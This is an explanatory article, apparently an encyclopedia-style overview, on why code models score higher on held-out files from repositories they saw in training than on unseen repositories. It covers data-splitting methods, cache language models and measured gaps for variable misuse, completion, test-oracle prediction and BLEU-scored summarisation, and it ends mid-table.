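# Why Code Models Score Higher on Repositories They Have Seen, and How Unseen-Repository Tests Show It

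## What does it mean to test a code model on a repository it has seen?

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes in part of a program and produces something a programmer would otherwise have to write, such as the next word of the code, a name, a comment or a repair. Most of these models learn from public repositories. A repository is one codebase under version control, such as the source code of a database or a web framework, and many papers call it a project.

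Testing a code model on a repository it has seen means testing it on code that was kept out of training but comes from a repository that supplied other training code. Models usually score higher on such code than on code from repositories that contributed nothing to training. For example, *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) describes a neural network trained to pick the right variable for a blank in a C# program. The network chose correctly 85.5% of the time when the blank came from a project with other files in the training data, and 78.2% of the time when it came from one of three projects with no files in the training data.

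A repository is seen if any of its files are in the model's training data, even if the test files are not. An unseen repository has no files in the training data. The seen-repository gap is the score on seen repositories minus the score on unseen ones, other things being equal. In the C# example, the gap is 7.3 percentage points.

### The tasks

Code models range from small networks for a single task to large language models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the large models, lists completion, translation, repair and generation of code among their uses. It also covers coding agents, tools to which a developer can hand a whole task from the terminal. Much of the research on unseen repositories uses narrower tasks, which are easier to score:

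- In next-token completion, the model predicts the next token (a word, number or symbol of the program) from the tokens before it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models outside their training data, give the example of a line that breaks off at `norm = np.`, where the next token is `linalg`.
- In the variable misuse task, the model chooses which of the variables in scope belongs at a blanked-out position. This is the task of the C# example, in which the compiler would have accepted 3.8 other variables at the average blank.
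- In variable naming and method naming, the model proposes a name for a variable from the way the code uses it, or for a method from the method's body.
- In code summarisation, the model describes a piece of code in a short natural-language text, such as the one-sentence comment above a Java method.
- In vulnerability detection, the model labels a function as open to attack or not.

### Training, validation and test sets

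Developers fit a model's parameters on a training set, so a good score on that set proves little. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, points out that a model that merely repeated the labels of its training samples would score perfectly on them and could still fail on anything new. This failure is called overfitting, and developers usually guard against it by scoring the model on a separate test set. They also set aside a validation set for comparing settings such as the length of training, because tuning those settings on the test set would leak knowledge of it into the model.

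The test score estimates how well the model will do in use only if the training and test samples are independent draws from the same distribution the tool will face in use. The scikit-learn manual warns that independence rarely holds in practice and that it fails when data come in groups of related samples, such as a medical dataset with several samples from each patient. A flexible model can learn the peculiarities of individual patients, do well on further samples from them and fail on new patients. To detect this failure, researchers have to keep all of some patients' samples out of training and test on those patients.

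Samples from one repository are related, like samples from one patient, because files in a repository share names, types and coding habits. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* that earlier work on summarisation had assumed independent samples, even though older comments in a project influence the style of newer ones. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, similarly objects to random splits because later samples from a project may reveal information about earlier ones.

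The effect can be large. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tried to predict how long single lines of code survive. An early classifier reached an AUC of 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gurov did not believe the figure, and found that the training and test sets contained lines from the same commits (a commit is one recorded change to a repository). Programmers often add such lines together and delete them together, so how long a line in the training set survives is a good guide to how long lines from the same commit survive in the test set.

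### Units of splitting

How much the training and test sets share depends on the unit that researchers keep whole when they split the data. For example, a dataset might contain two small repositories, `ledger` and `chess`. `ledger` has a file `tax.py` with the functions `add_tax` and `remove_tax`, and a file `invoice.py` with the function `total`. `chess` has one file, `board.py`, with the functions `move` and `undo`. The programmers wrote `remove_tax` and `undo` in 2025 and everything else in 2023.

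| Split by | Training set | Test set | Nearest relatives of the test code in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | `add_tax`, `total`, `undo` | `remove_tax`, `move` | Functions from the same file |
| File | `tax.py`, `board.py` | `invoice.py` | A file from the same repository |
| Repository | All of `ledger` | All of `chess` | Other repositories only |
| Date (start of 2025) | `add_tax`, `total`, `move` | `remove_tax`, `undo` | Older code from the same file |

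Function-level and file-level splits assign functions or files at random, so code from one repository can be in both the training and test sets. A repository-level split puts each repository entirely in one set. A time-based split trains on older code and tests on newer code. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) includes a split by class, and Gurov also split by commit and by directory. The names for these splits vary. Nie and colleagues call a random split of samples pooled from many projects "mixed-project", a repository-level split "cross-project" and a time-based split "time-segmented".

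Koh and colleagues model the training data as a mixture Σ q(d)·P(d), where P(d) is the distribution of code in repository d and q(d) is that repository's share of the training data. The test data are a mixture Σ r(d)·P(d) with their own shares r(d). A random file-level split makes r(d) roughly equal to q(d) for every repository, while a repository-level split makes r(d) zero wherever q(d) is above zero. In a repository-level split, the training and test repositories can still be random draws from one pool, in which case the independence assumption applies to repositories instead of files.

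A random file-level split almost never produces an unseen repository. Suppose that 20% of all files go to the test set and the rest go to training. If a test file comes from a repository of 20 files, the chance that the other 19 are also in the test set is 0.2¹⁹, or about one in 19 trillion. On average, about 15 of those 19 are in training. Twenty files is a realistic size, since Py150, a dataset of Python code that Koh and colleagues adapted, has 150,000 files from 8,421 repositories, or about 18 per repository. The chance is much higher only for very small repositories. If a repository has two files and one is in the test set, the other is also there one time in five.

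The original Py150 split put 100,000 files in the training set and 50,000 in the test set without regard to repositories. Koh and colleagues split the data again so that models could be tested on both seen and unseen repositories. Their training set has 79,866 files from 5,477 repositories. One test set has 20,000 other files from those repositories, and another has 39,974 files from 2,471 repositories that are absent from training.

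Splitting data by repository does not necessarily split it by date. *AuraForge* (2026), which trains coding agents on security fixes, uses a repository-level split that favours recent vulnerabilities, with 69 of its 82 test cases dating from 2026. The training set also has records from 2026, however, so the split is not strictly chronological. Conversely, a time-based split can still draw every test case from repositories seen in training. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026), a dataset for vulnerability detection in Java, provides random, repository-level and time-based splits of the same data. It also provides a split without near-duplicates (functions that match except for small edits) and one that holds out whole families of vulnerability.

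A "held-out" score can come from a test on seen repositories, unseen repositories, or both. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026), which presents a system that searches for the faulty lines behind a bug report, keeps all samples from the same report on one side of the split between training and test data. But each side gets a representative mix of projects, so the test covers seen repositories. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) splits one of its datasets by repository, except for the largest repository, which makes up nearly half the data and appears on both sides. Of the 109 held-out code-generation tasks, 47 come from that seen repository and 62 from unseen ones, so an average over all 109 combines performance on seen and unseen repositories.

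Changing the split can also change more than whether the model has seen the test repository. Devign, a vulnerability-detection dataset, contains functions from two repositories, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) compares a random split with a repository-level split that uses FFmpeg for training and QEMU for testing. The random split has 21,854 training functions and the repository-level split has 9,769, so a lower score on the repository-level split could come partly from the smaller training set.

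### Three ways a repository can be seen

Current models are usually trained in more than one round. Pre-training comes first and uses a large general corpus, and fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller dataset for one task. A repository can be in either dataset, so a model may still have seen it in pre-training even if a careful split keeps it out of the fine-tuning data.

Koh and colleagues started from CodeGPT, whose pre-training data, CodeSearchNet, overlap with Py150. They therefore placed every repository that appears in CodeSearchNet on the training side and kept it out of the validation and test sets. Their unseen repositories appear in neither CodeSearchNet nor the fine-tuning data. Their seen test files come from repositories that the model saw only in fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

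Outsiders cannot inspect the pre-training data of large commercial models, so researchers usually have to rely on dates. Szolnoki and Antal compare the publication date of each vulnerability in their test set with the cutoff of a model's pre-training data. Their time-based split has a test set of 12,139 methods. None of its vulnerabilities was published before the cutoff of CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, but 7,194 of the methods (59%) belong to vulnerabilities that were already public by Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff in March 2025. The same test case can therefore be new to one model and possibly in another's training data. Even a vulnerability published after the cutoff may be in a project whose older files were in the pre-training data, so a late date does not make the repository unseen.

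The third way a model can see a repository is through the prompt, the text it receives when it is used. For example, *Code Summarization Beyond Function Level* (2025) tests models that receive the surrounding class along with the function to be summarised. The model's parameters don't need to hold anything about the repository, because the prompt includes the relevant code.

Only exposure to a repository in pre-training or fine-tuning can inflate a held-out score, because it gives the model an advantage that it will lack on a user's own, unseen repository. Including repository files in the prompt is ordinary use, since a tool in a programmer's editor can read the open repository whether it is new or old. The test only has to keep the answer out of the prompt and supply no files that the tool would lack in practice.

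### Two readings of a gap

Whether a higher score on seen repositories is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, treat dependence between training and test samples as leakage, which usually inflates results, unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. A score on seen repositories can therefore be good evidence of how well a tool will work on those repositories but poor evidence of how well it will work on others.

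LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, call the extra score from a function-level split "false" because training on functions from the test projects is unrealistic. They make an exception for a tool in a programmer's editor, which could properly learn from older code in the same project.

People also disagree about what the model has learned. One view is that it has memorised particular names, copied functions or labels from the repository and reproduces them, so its score overstates what it can do with code in general. The other view is that it has adapted to a domain. A repository has its own vocabulary, types and conventions, and a model trained on part of it has learned some of them, much as a programmer does in the first months of a job. Allamanis and colleagues lean towards the second view, and believe that the main difficulty with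 a new project is its unknown type hierarchy (which types are special cases of which others) and its different vocabulary.

The two scores alone cannot show how the model arrived at its correct answers. Suppose a model trained on `tax.py` correctly completes `tax.` with `add_tax` in `invoice.py`. The test counts this as correct whether the model is repeating a string from training or has learned which functions the tax module offers and which of them an invoice needs.

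## Why does training on part of a repository help with the rest of it?

Files in one repository use many of the same names, types and functions, often in the same short sequences. A model trained on some of the files learns how likely those sequences are, and many of them also appear in the held-out files. In the `ledger` example, a model trained on `tax.py` has already seen the name `add_tax`, while a model trained only on `chess` has to predict it from among all the names a programmer might choose.

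### What the files share

Names are the largest part of the overlap. An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable, function, class or type, and *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) stresses that developers are free to create any identifiers they like. The files of a repository typically share:

- Coined identifiers. Developers tend to reuse a new name close to where they introduced it. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, give the example of a private Java method, which may appear many times in one file and nowhere else. Directories have vocabularies of their own in the same way.
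- A private type hierarchy. If `ledger` has a class `Document` with the special cases `Invoice` and `CreditNote`, files throughout the repository will create such objects and pass them around.
- Internal interfaces, meaning the functions that one part of the repository offers to the others, with the arguments they expect.
- Boilerplate, such as the same licence notice, imports and logging set-up at the top of every file.
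- Layout. Directory names reappear in import paths and package declarations. Thousands of different words can follow `package org.` in Java, but the right one is usually in a neighbouring file, as Xu, He and colleagues point out in *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models* (2021).
- Authors' habits, such as a preference for `idx` over `i` or a particular way of handling errors.

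Some repositories also contain copies of whole files, which increase the overlap further.

### Cross-entropy

Researchers measure how predictable code is with cross-entropy. A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and the token that actually follows costs −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 costs 10 bits. The cross-entropy of a text is the average cost of its n tokens:

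H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A lower H is better. If one model's H is one bit per token lower than another's, it gives the correct token twice the probability, on a geometric average. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of H.

The simplest language models for code are n-gram models, which count short sequences of tokens. A trigram model, for example, estimates the probability of a token from how often it followed the previous two tokens in the training data. It also assigns a little probability to sequences that never occurred there, which is called smoothing.

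In *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, Allamanis and Sutton (2013) trained a trigram model on 10,968 Java projects and tested it on 3,817 others, including the search engine Elasticsearch. In one Elasticsearch method, the model gave `null` a probability of 0.86 after `task ==`, which is a surprisal of 0.2 bits. It gave `NullPointerException` a probability of 0.028 after `throw new`, or 5.2 bits. A call to the method `doSubmit` had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or almost 23 bits, as much as a hundred tokens like `null` combined.

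### Predictability within and across projects

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that code is "natural", meaning that people write it in repetitive and predictable ways, as they do English. They asked whether the repetition comes from the programming language or from the individual project. For each of 10 Java projects, they trained a trigram model on 90% of the lines and measured its cross-entropy on the other 10%, averaging over ten splits. They also trained a model on each project and measured its cross-entropy on each of the other nine.

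Each of the ten projects, even the smallest at about 62,000 lines, was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's. Java's syntax therefore wasn't the only source of regularity, since a model trained on one project would then have done as well on the others. Hindle and colleagues reported a cross-entropy of 3 to 4 bits for their models, and Allamanis and Sutton later used 6 bits as the baseline for prediction across projects.

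The comparison probably overstates how much training on one file helps with another, because splitting by lines puts lines from the same file in both the training and test sets. In another experiment, Hindle and colleagues held out 40 whole files from each of five projects and trained on the remaining files. They combined the model's suggestions with those of Eclipse, a programming editor. For tokens of up to six characters, the combination made 33% to 67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone.

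About half of the model's successful suggestions were not Java keywords, and Hindle and colleagues count that half as project-specific. But their examples include `println`, `toString` and `IOException`, which come from Java's standard library, so a model could have learned them from almost any Java project.

Authors' habits are harder to isolate, since the same people often write much of a repository. In *Products, Developers, and Milestones*, Saraiva, Bird and Zimmermann (2015) studied C# code from Microsoft Office. They trained trigram models on half of the files and tested them on the other half. On Word's test files, a model trained only on Word had a cross-entropy of 11.84 bits, compared with 15.37 bits for a model trained on all of Office. The single-product models also did better for Excel (13.86 compared with 15.52) and PowerPoint (14.75 compared with 15.33).

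Saraiva and colleagues then built models from the changes made by the five most active developers. For every developer and all three applications, a model of the developer's changes to that application did better than a model of their changes across Office. Developers' habits therefore seem to depend partly on the code they are working on. However, some of the difference may come from the simple smoothing method, which adds a small count to every possible token and so penalises models with larger vocabularies.

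### Cache language models

A cache language model keeps separate counts for nearby code and for everything else, which makes the contribution of the nearby code easy to see. It mixes two probabilities:

P(token) = λ·P_local + (1−λ)·P_global

P_global comes from a large collection of other repositories, P_local comes from the nearby code, and λ is the weight on the nearby code. Suppose the next token is `add_tax`. The name is rare in the world's code, so P_global is one in a million and the token costs about 20 bits. In the rest of `ledger`, `add_tax` follows the same context 2% of the time, so P_local is 0.02. With λ = 0.3, the mixture is

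0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.000001 = 0.0060007

and the cost falls to about 7.4 bits.

The cache increases the loss on some other tokens. If the nearby code gives a token no probability at all, the mixture multiplies its global probability by 0.7, which adds about half a bit to its loss. Even if this happened to all the other tokens, the cache would lower the average loss as long as about one token in 25 improved as much as `add_tax`.

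Zhaopeng Tu and colleagues introduced the cache model for code in 2014, after observing that Java code repeats itself locally, a property they called localness. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) notes that this kind of cache brings no improvement for English. For code, the gain can be large. Hellendoorn and Devanbu trained n-gram models on 107 Java projects and tested them on 38 others, using a fixed vocabulary of about 74,000 words. Adding a cache of the current file reduced cross-entropy from 3.94 to 2.45 bits.

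Hellendoorn and Devanbu also extended the cache beyond the current file. Their nested model keeps separate counts for each directory on the path to the file, and gives more weight to code that is closer. In one test, the models could use the whole test project except the file they were predicting, as a tool could when a programmer is maintaining existing code. The vocabulary was unlimited in this test, which makes prediction harder. The results, in bits per token, were:

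| Counts from other files | Without a cache of the current file | With a cache of the current file |
|---|---|---|
| All in one pool | 5.30 | 3.32 |
| Nested by directory | 2.94 | 2.23 |

The pooled and nested models learned from the same files. A test project averages about 140,000 tokens, a small part of the pooled model's collection, which also includes 16 million tokens from the training projects. The nested model gives nearby files more weight, which saved 2.36 bits per token. Having a repository's files in the training data is therefore not enough for an n-gram model, which also needs a way to identify the counts that apply to the current file.

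### How a neural network stores the same information

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights (its numerical parameters) rather than in a table of counts. During training, it predicts each token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual token more likely in similar contexts. If `tax.py` and other files from `ledger` are in the training set, every call to `add_tax` in those files changes the weights a little. After enough calls, the weights hold much the same information as P_local.

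The network also has to recognise when that information applies. Imports, type names and variable names in the context can indicate which repository the code comes from, so they serve the same purpose as directories in the nested cache.

Hellendoorn and Devanbu's experiments include a direct test of storage in weights. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text token by token and keeps a running summary, on the same 107 projects. Its cross-entropy on the 38 unseen projects was 3.22 bits. When they let the network train once on each piece of test code after predicting it, the figure fell to 1.84 bits. The architecture was the same in both runs, but in the second the weights had also been trained on earlier files from the test projects. The drop of 1.38 bits means the correct token became about 2.6 times as probable on average. Some of this gain could come from other projects in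 the test set, but training on 107 projects had only brought the network to 3.22 bits, so most of it probably came from files in the same project.

Unlike a cache, this network could not store words outside its fixed vocabulary. It replaced each one with a single "unknown" token and received credit for predicting that token. On the first million test tokens, the updated network scored 1.73 bits with this credit and 3.93 without it. It had learned where an unfamiliar name belonged but could not produce the name. Later models avoid this problem by splitting words into smaller pieces that can be combined to spell any name.

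A model has not been trained on a new repository, and its weights usually stay fixed during use. When they stay fixed, the model can learn about the repository only from code it receives at the time, for example in a prompt.

Xu and colleagues measured how much such code improves a network's predictions while its weights stay fixed. They trained a Transformer network on 13,362 Java projects and tested it on 38 others. It predicted 75.6% of tokens correctly, with a perplexity of 3.07 (1.62 bits per token).

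They then gave the model a searchable store built from the other held-out files. Each entry pairs a context, stored as the network's list of numbers for it, with the token that followed. For each prediction, the model finds the most similar contexts in the store and uses the tokens that followed them to compute a probability for the next token. It mixes this with the network's own probability using the same formula as the cache, with λ = 0.25. Accuracy rose to 83.9% and perplexity fell to 2.18 (1.12 bits). Many of the network's errors therefore came from missing information about the code around the file, which the store could supply.

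The store also contained code from other test projects, but matches from the same project were correct more often, and matches from the same subdirectory were correct most often. In one example, the model had to continue a web address beginning `http://www` in a Twitter client. A match from the same client led to `twitter`, while one from a Google library led to `googleapis`. The network's similarity measure rated the Google match slightly closer, so it did not always favour local code. Still, it generally placed contexts from the same project closer together, even though the network had trained on none of these projects.

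### What carries over to a new repository

Much of what a model learns is useful in any repository. To separate syntax from names, Allamanis and Sutton trained a second version of their trigram model that replaced every identifier with the same placeholder. This version stopped improving after about 100,000 of the 264 million training lines, so by then it had learned all the syntax a trigram model can learn. The full model kept improving as the training set grew, which they attribute to better prediction of identifiers and literals (values such as numbers and strings). Where the full model gave `doSubmit` almost no chance, the placeholder version gave a 45.5% probability that an identifier would come next.

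Standard libraries and common idioms also carry over between projects. `NullPointerException` is part of Java, and programmers usually follow `for (i = 0; i < 10` with `; i++)`. A larger training set contains more of these shared patterns. Allamanis and Sutton's full model averaged 4.9 bits on unseen projects, compared with the earlier 6 bits, so some code that looks project-specific when the training set is small resembles code in other projects.

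The benefit of more training code depends on the kind of name. Averaged over all tokens, predicting method names took 0.2 more bits per token than the placeholder version, type names 0.5 more and variable names 0.9 more. The extra bits for variable names gradually fell as the training set grew, while those for type and method names hardly changed. This would be expected if many type and method names belong to private type hierarchies and internal interfaces, which a model cannot learn from other repositories.

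New names are only part of the difficulty. The unseen projects introduced an average of 56 new identifiers per 1,000 lines, but in five sample projects the training set already contained about 95% of the identifiers. So for most positions, the right name is already in the training data, and the difficulty is predicting that it belongs there.

Even new names often have familiar parts. A model that has never seen `add_tax`, for example, has almost certainly seen `add` and `tax`. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) reports tests of n-gram models on function names from 20 projects. Leaving out functions that were missing from the vocabulary made whole names easier to predict. When the models predicted parts of names instead, cross-entropy was much lower, and leaving out those functions made no difference.

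How much worse a model does on a new repository therefore depends on how closely that repository resembles the model's training data. In Allamanis and Sutton's tests on unseen projects, the model's cross-entropy was 2.74 bits per token on a lightly modified Android app template and 7.84 on a research program for hierarchical clustering.

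## How large is the drop on unseen repositories?

Researchers measure the drop with two kinds of experiment. In one, they train a single model and test it on held-out files from seen repositories and on code from unseen ones. In the other, they split the same data once by function and once by repository, and train a separate model on each split. Scores were lower on unseen repositories in every comparison below, by about 6% to 96% of the seen score.

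These measurements date from 2017 to 2023, and most are of small models trained from scratch for one task. The largest model in Nie and colleagues' experiments has 68 million parameters, while large language models have billions. The figures are still useful for comparing tasks and test designs, but they don't show how much a current model's score would drop on unseen repositories.

### Points, relative drops and growth in errors

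The same drop can look small or large depending on how it is measured. In the C# example, the accuracy of Allamanis and colleagues' graph network fell from 85.5% on seen repositories to 78.2% on unseen ones. That is a drop of 7.3 percentage points, or 8.5% in relative terms, but the error rate rose by about half, from 14.5% to 21.8%.

For a seen accuracy s and an unseen accuracy u, the three measures are:

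- gap in points: s − u
- relative drop: (s − u) / s
- growth in errors: (s − u) / (1 − s)

All three measures start from the same difference but divide it by different quantities. When a model is accurate, s is large and 1 − s is small, so the relative drop looks small and the growth in errors looks large. The two are equal at a seen accuracy of 50%, and below that the relative drop is larger. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 20% to 10% loses half its correct answers, but its errors grow by an eighth, from 80% to 90%.

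The best measure depends on how people use the tool. The growth in errors matters most if a programmer accepts most suggestions and has to find the wrong ones later. For a programmer who ignores most suggestions and benefits from the occasional good one, the relative drop is closer to what they would notice.

### Choosing and naming variables in C#

Allamanis and colleagues built their dataset from 29 popular C# projects on GitHub, with about 2.9 million lines of code. They used two projects for development and kept three as the unseen test set. They split the files of the other 23 at random, with 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for the seen test set.

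Their network represents a file as a graph. The nodes are the file's tokens and grammatical units, and some edges connect each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or changed it. The network passes information along the edges for eight steps and then scores each variable that could fill the blank. For comparison, they trained two simpler networks on the same task. The local model receives the code around the blank, but only the name and type of each candidate variable. The usage model also receives the code around every other place where a candidate appears.

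They tested the graph network and the usage model on variable naming as well, along with a short-context model that reads only four tokens on each side of every use. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Model | Seen | Unseen | Gap (points) | Relative drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | Local | 50.0 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 42% | 42% |
| Variable misuse | Usage | 73.7 | 60.2 | 13.5 | 18% | 51% |
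| Variable misuse | Graph | 85.5 | 78.2 | 7.3 | 9% | 50% |
| Variable naming | Short-context | 36.1 | 22.7 | 13.4 | 37% | 21% |
| Variable naming | Usage | 42.9 | 23.4 | 19.5 | 45% | 34% |
| Variable naming | Graph | 53.6 | 44.0 | 9.6 | 18% | 21% |

On variable misuse, the gap in points between seen and unseen projects shrinks as the models use more of the file. The local model loses the most, and its unseen score is not far above guessing. The average blank has 4.8 candidates, including the right one, so a random guess would succeed at least 21% of the time, and the true figure is higher because many blanks have only two or three candidates. Most of the local model's advantage over guessing therefore depended on having seen the project. The graph network can use evidence from the test file itself, such as where the program last changed each variable, which is available in any project.

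For naming, accuracy counts only exact matches. Allamanis and colleagues also scored the parts of each name, such as `input`, `stream` and `buffer` in `inputStreamBuffer`. They used F1, which combines the share of proposed parts that are correct with the share of correct parts that the model proposed. The graph network's F1 fell only from 65.8% on seen projects to 62.0% on unseen ones. It still found most of the right parts on unseen projects, but it produced the exact name less often.

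The graph network scored lower on unseen projects however many candidates a blank had. With two candidates, it scored 91.6% on seen projects and 85.7% on unseen ones. With eight or more, it scored 77.5% and 62.4%. The gap therefore can't be due only to unseen projects having more candidates per blank, though those projects could still be harder in other ways.

A more serious problem is that one project, the trading engine Lean, supplies about 26,400 of the roughly 29,900 blanks in the three unseen projects, or 88%. The other two are a command-line parser and a text-formatting library. The unseen score therefore mostly reflects performance on Lean, and using a different project in its place could have made the gap noticeably larger or smaller.

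The gap also changed with the training data. Allamanis and colleagues had to leave GPL-licensed projects out of the dataset they released. When they repeated the variable misuse experiment on that dataset, the graph network scored 84.0% on seen projects and 74.1% on unseen ones, a gap of 9.9 points instead of 7.3. The released unseen test set still has about 30,000 blanks, so it probably covers the same three projects. If so, training on fewer projects lowered the network's accuracy by about four points on unseen code and by less than two on seen code.

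### Seven graph networks on the same test

Brockschmidt (2020), in *GNN-FiLM*, trained seven kinds of graph network on the released data, several times each. Each kind's average accuracy was between 85.7% and 87.2% on seen projects and between 79.3% and 81.4% on unseen ones. Accuracy fell by 5.5 to 6.4 points, and error rates were 42% to 47% higher on unseen projects.

The best and worst of the seven networks were 1.5 points apart on seen projects and 2.1 points apart on unseen ones. Whether a network had seen the project therefore affected its score more than the choice among these networks did.

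Even so, the gap was smaller than in the original experiment. Brockschmidt included the same type of network that Allamanis and colleagues had used. Compared with their results on the released data, its score was 1.7 points higher on seen projects and 5.2 points higher on unseen ones. The new version did not use variable types, and it linked names that share a part, an idea from earlier work on a graph-structured cache. Both changes could plausibly help with a new project, where the types are unfamiliar but the names often have familiar parts. But Brockschmidt also searched for better training settings, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

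For all seven networks, scores also varied more between runs on unseen projects than on seen ones. For one network, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on seen projects and 0.9 on unseen ones. Brockschmidt chose settings and stopping points using validation files from seen projects. Two versions of a network can score equally well on those files and still differ on new code, which makes an unseen score from a single run less reliable.

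### Completing Python code

Koh and colleagues tested CodeGPT's next-token completion on their repository-level split of Py150, scoring it on the tokens that name methods and classes. After fine-tuning, the model predicted 75.4% of these tokens correctly in seen repositories and 67.9% in unseen ones. This is a drop of 7.5 points, or 10% of the seen score, and the error rate was 30% higher in unseen repositories.

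The unseen test files here come from 2,471 repositories, many more than in the C# result, so no single program can determine the score. The gap appeared even though CodeGPT had also learned from a large collection of other code in pre-training.

However, Py150 cannot show that large gaps between repositories are typical, because Koh and colleagues selected it for a benchmark on the effects of unfamiliar data and accepted only datasets on which those effects were substantial. They also looked at datasets outside programming on which a similar change of source caused little or no drop.

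### Predicting whether a test will pass

A modest drop in the headline score can hide a much larger failure. *Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada, Varli and colleagues, 2022) describes SEER, a neural network that predicts whether a method will pass a unit test, which is a short piece of code that calls the method and checks what it does. SEER reads the source code of the method and the test, with the check removed, and makes its prediction without running either.

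The dataset has 101,613 pairs of a test and a method from 17 Java projects. Some of the bugs in the methods are real, but a program inserted most of them by making small changes. On held-out pairs from seen projects, 86% of SEER's "pass" answers were correct (its precision), and it answered "pass" for 93% of the passing tests (its recall). Ibrahimzada and colleagues then trained SEER on only the five projects with the most pairs and tested it on the others. Precision fell to 77% and recall to 82%, which they describe as a negligible drop.

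Precision and recall are misleading here because the unseen projects have a different ratio of passing to failing pairs than the full dataset. In the full dataset, failing pairs outnumber passing ones by two to one, so a program that always answered "pass" would have a precision of 33%. In the unseen projects, passing pairs outnumber failing ones by 3.5 to one. The same program would have a precision of 78% and a recall of 100% on those projects, beating SEER on both.

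*Insight Into SEER* (Lekan and Choquette, 2023) repeated the unseen test and counted passing and failing pairs separately. On unseen projects, SEER was right about 81.6% of the passing pairs but only 14.1% of the failing ones, whereas on seen projects it had recognised about 93% of failing pairs. It answered "fail" for 18.4% of the unseen passing pairs, slightly more often than for the failing ones.

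Overall accuracy was 66.7% on unseen projects, compared with 93% on seen projects. The drop is 26 points, and the error rate is nearly five times as high. Part of the drop may be because the test on seen projects was unusually easy. Ibrahimzada and colleagues split the data by pair, so versions of the same method with different artificial bugs could be in both the training and test sets.

Lekan and Choquette also tried SEER on a new dataset from 25 Java systems, in which about 91% of the tests passed. SEER correctly classified 97.3% of the passing tests but only 7.0% of the failing ones. Missing vocabulary may have contributed to the poor result on failing tests, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. SEER's fixed vocabulary lacked 35% of the tokens in this dataset, and Ibrahimzada and colleagues had found that SEER did better on unseen projects whose vocabulary overlapped more with the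 training projects. But when Lekan and Choquette kept only the pairs with few missing tokens, SEER was no better at recognising failures.

### Scoring comments with BLEU

Experiments that split one dataset in two ways mostly use code summarisation, where a correct comment can have many wordings. Researchers usually score the comments with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 100. It compares a generated comment with the one the programmer wrote:

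BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the generated comment that also occur in the programmer's comment, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP penalizes generated comments that are too short.

If the programmer wrote "return the total of the invoice" and the model produced "return the total of the order", the BLEU score is 76, even though the model's comment names the wrong thing. The model's comment matches 5/6 of the single words, 4/5 of the two-word sequences, 3/4 of the three-word sequences and 2/3 of the four-word sequences, and the two comments are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty. A model can therefore raise its score a lot by knowing a repository's stock phrases.

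BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* lists six variants of the formula in use, some of them implemented in faulty software. For the same comments from one model, the variants gave scores from 26 to 52. Comparing two scores from the same experiment is safer, as long as both use the same variant. BLEU can't be used to measure the growth in errors, because the score is not a share of correct answers.

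### Splitting the same comments by function and by repository

LeClair and McMillan used 2.1 million Java methods and their comments, from more than 28,000 projects, to test the effect of the split. They split the data randomly four times by function and four times by repository, and trained the same kind of translation network on each split. Repeating the splits makes the results less dependent on any one unusually easy or hard test set.

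| Split | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By function | 20.97 | 23.74 | 23.67 | 23.68 | 23.02 |
| By repository | 17.81 | 16.73 | 17.11 | 17.99 | 17.41 |

Scores average 5.6 points lower with a repository-level split than with a function-level split, a relative drop of 24%. LeClair and McMillan describe the same gap as an increase of nearly one third, because they divide by the lower score. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the lowest function-level score is about three points above the highest repository-level score. Training set size isn't the cause, because every split left about 1.94 million methods for training.

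They had removed automatically generated code from the dataset before these tests. With a repository-level split, putting it back raised the average score by only about half a point, so the choice of split affected scores far more than the generated code did.

*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* extends the comparison to five models and two Java datasets. One is a filtered version of Funcom, the dataset that LeClair and McMillan released, and the other is the Java part of CodeSearchNet, with about 496,000 methods. For CodeSearchNet there is also a split by class, which keeps all methods of a Java class together. The BLEU scores were:

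| Model | CodeSearchNet, by function | CodeSearchNet, by class | CodeSearchNet, by repository | Funcom, by function | Funcom, by repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNN | 12.71 | 9.57 | 3.32 | 18.68 | 12.64 |
| Deepcom | 7.85 | 6.14 | 1.98 | 11.65 | 9.12 |
| Astattgru | 15.83 | 11.72 | 6.86 | 21.73 | 15.58 |
| Rencos | 19.56 | 14.37 | 6.65 | 23.81 | 15.47 |
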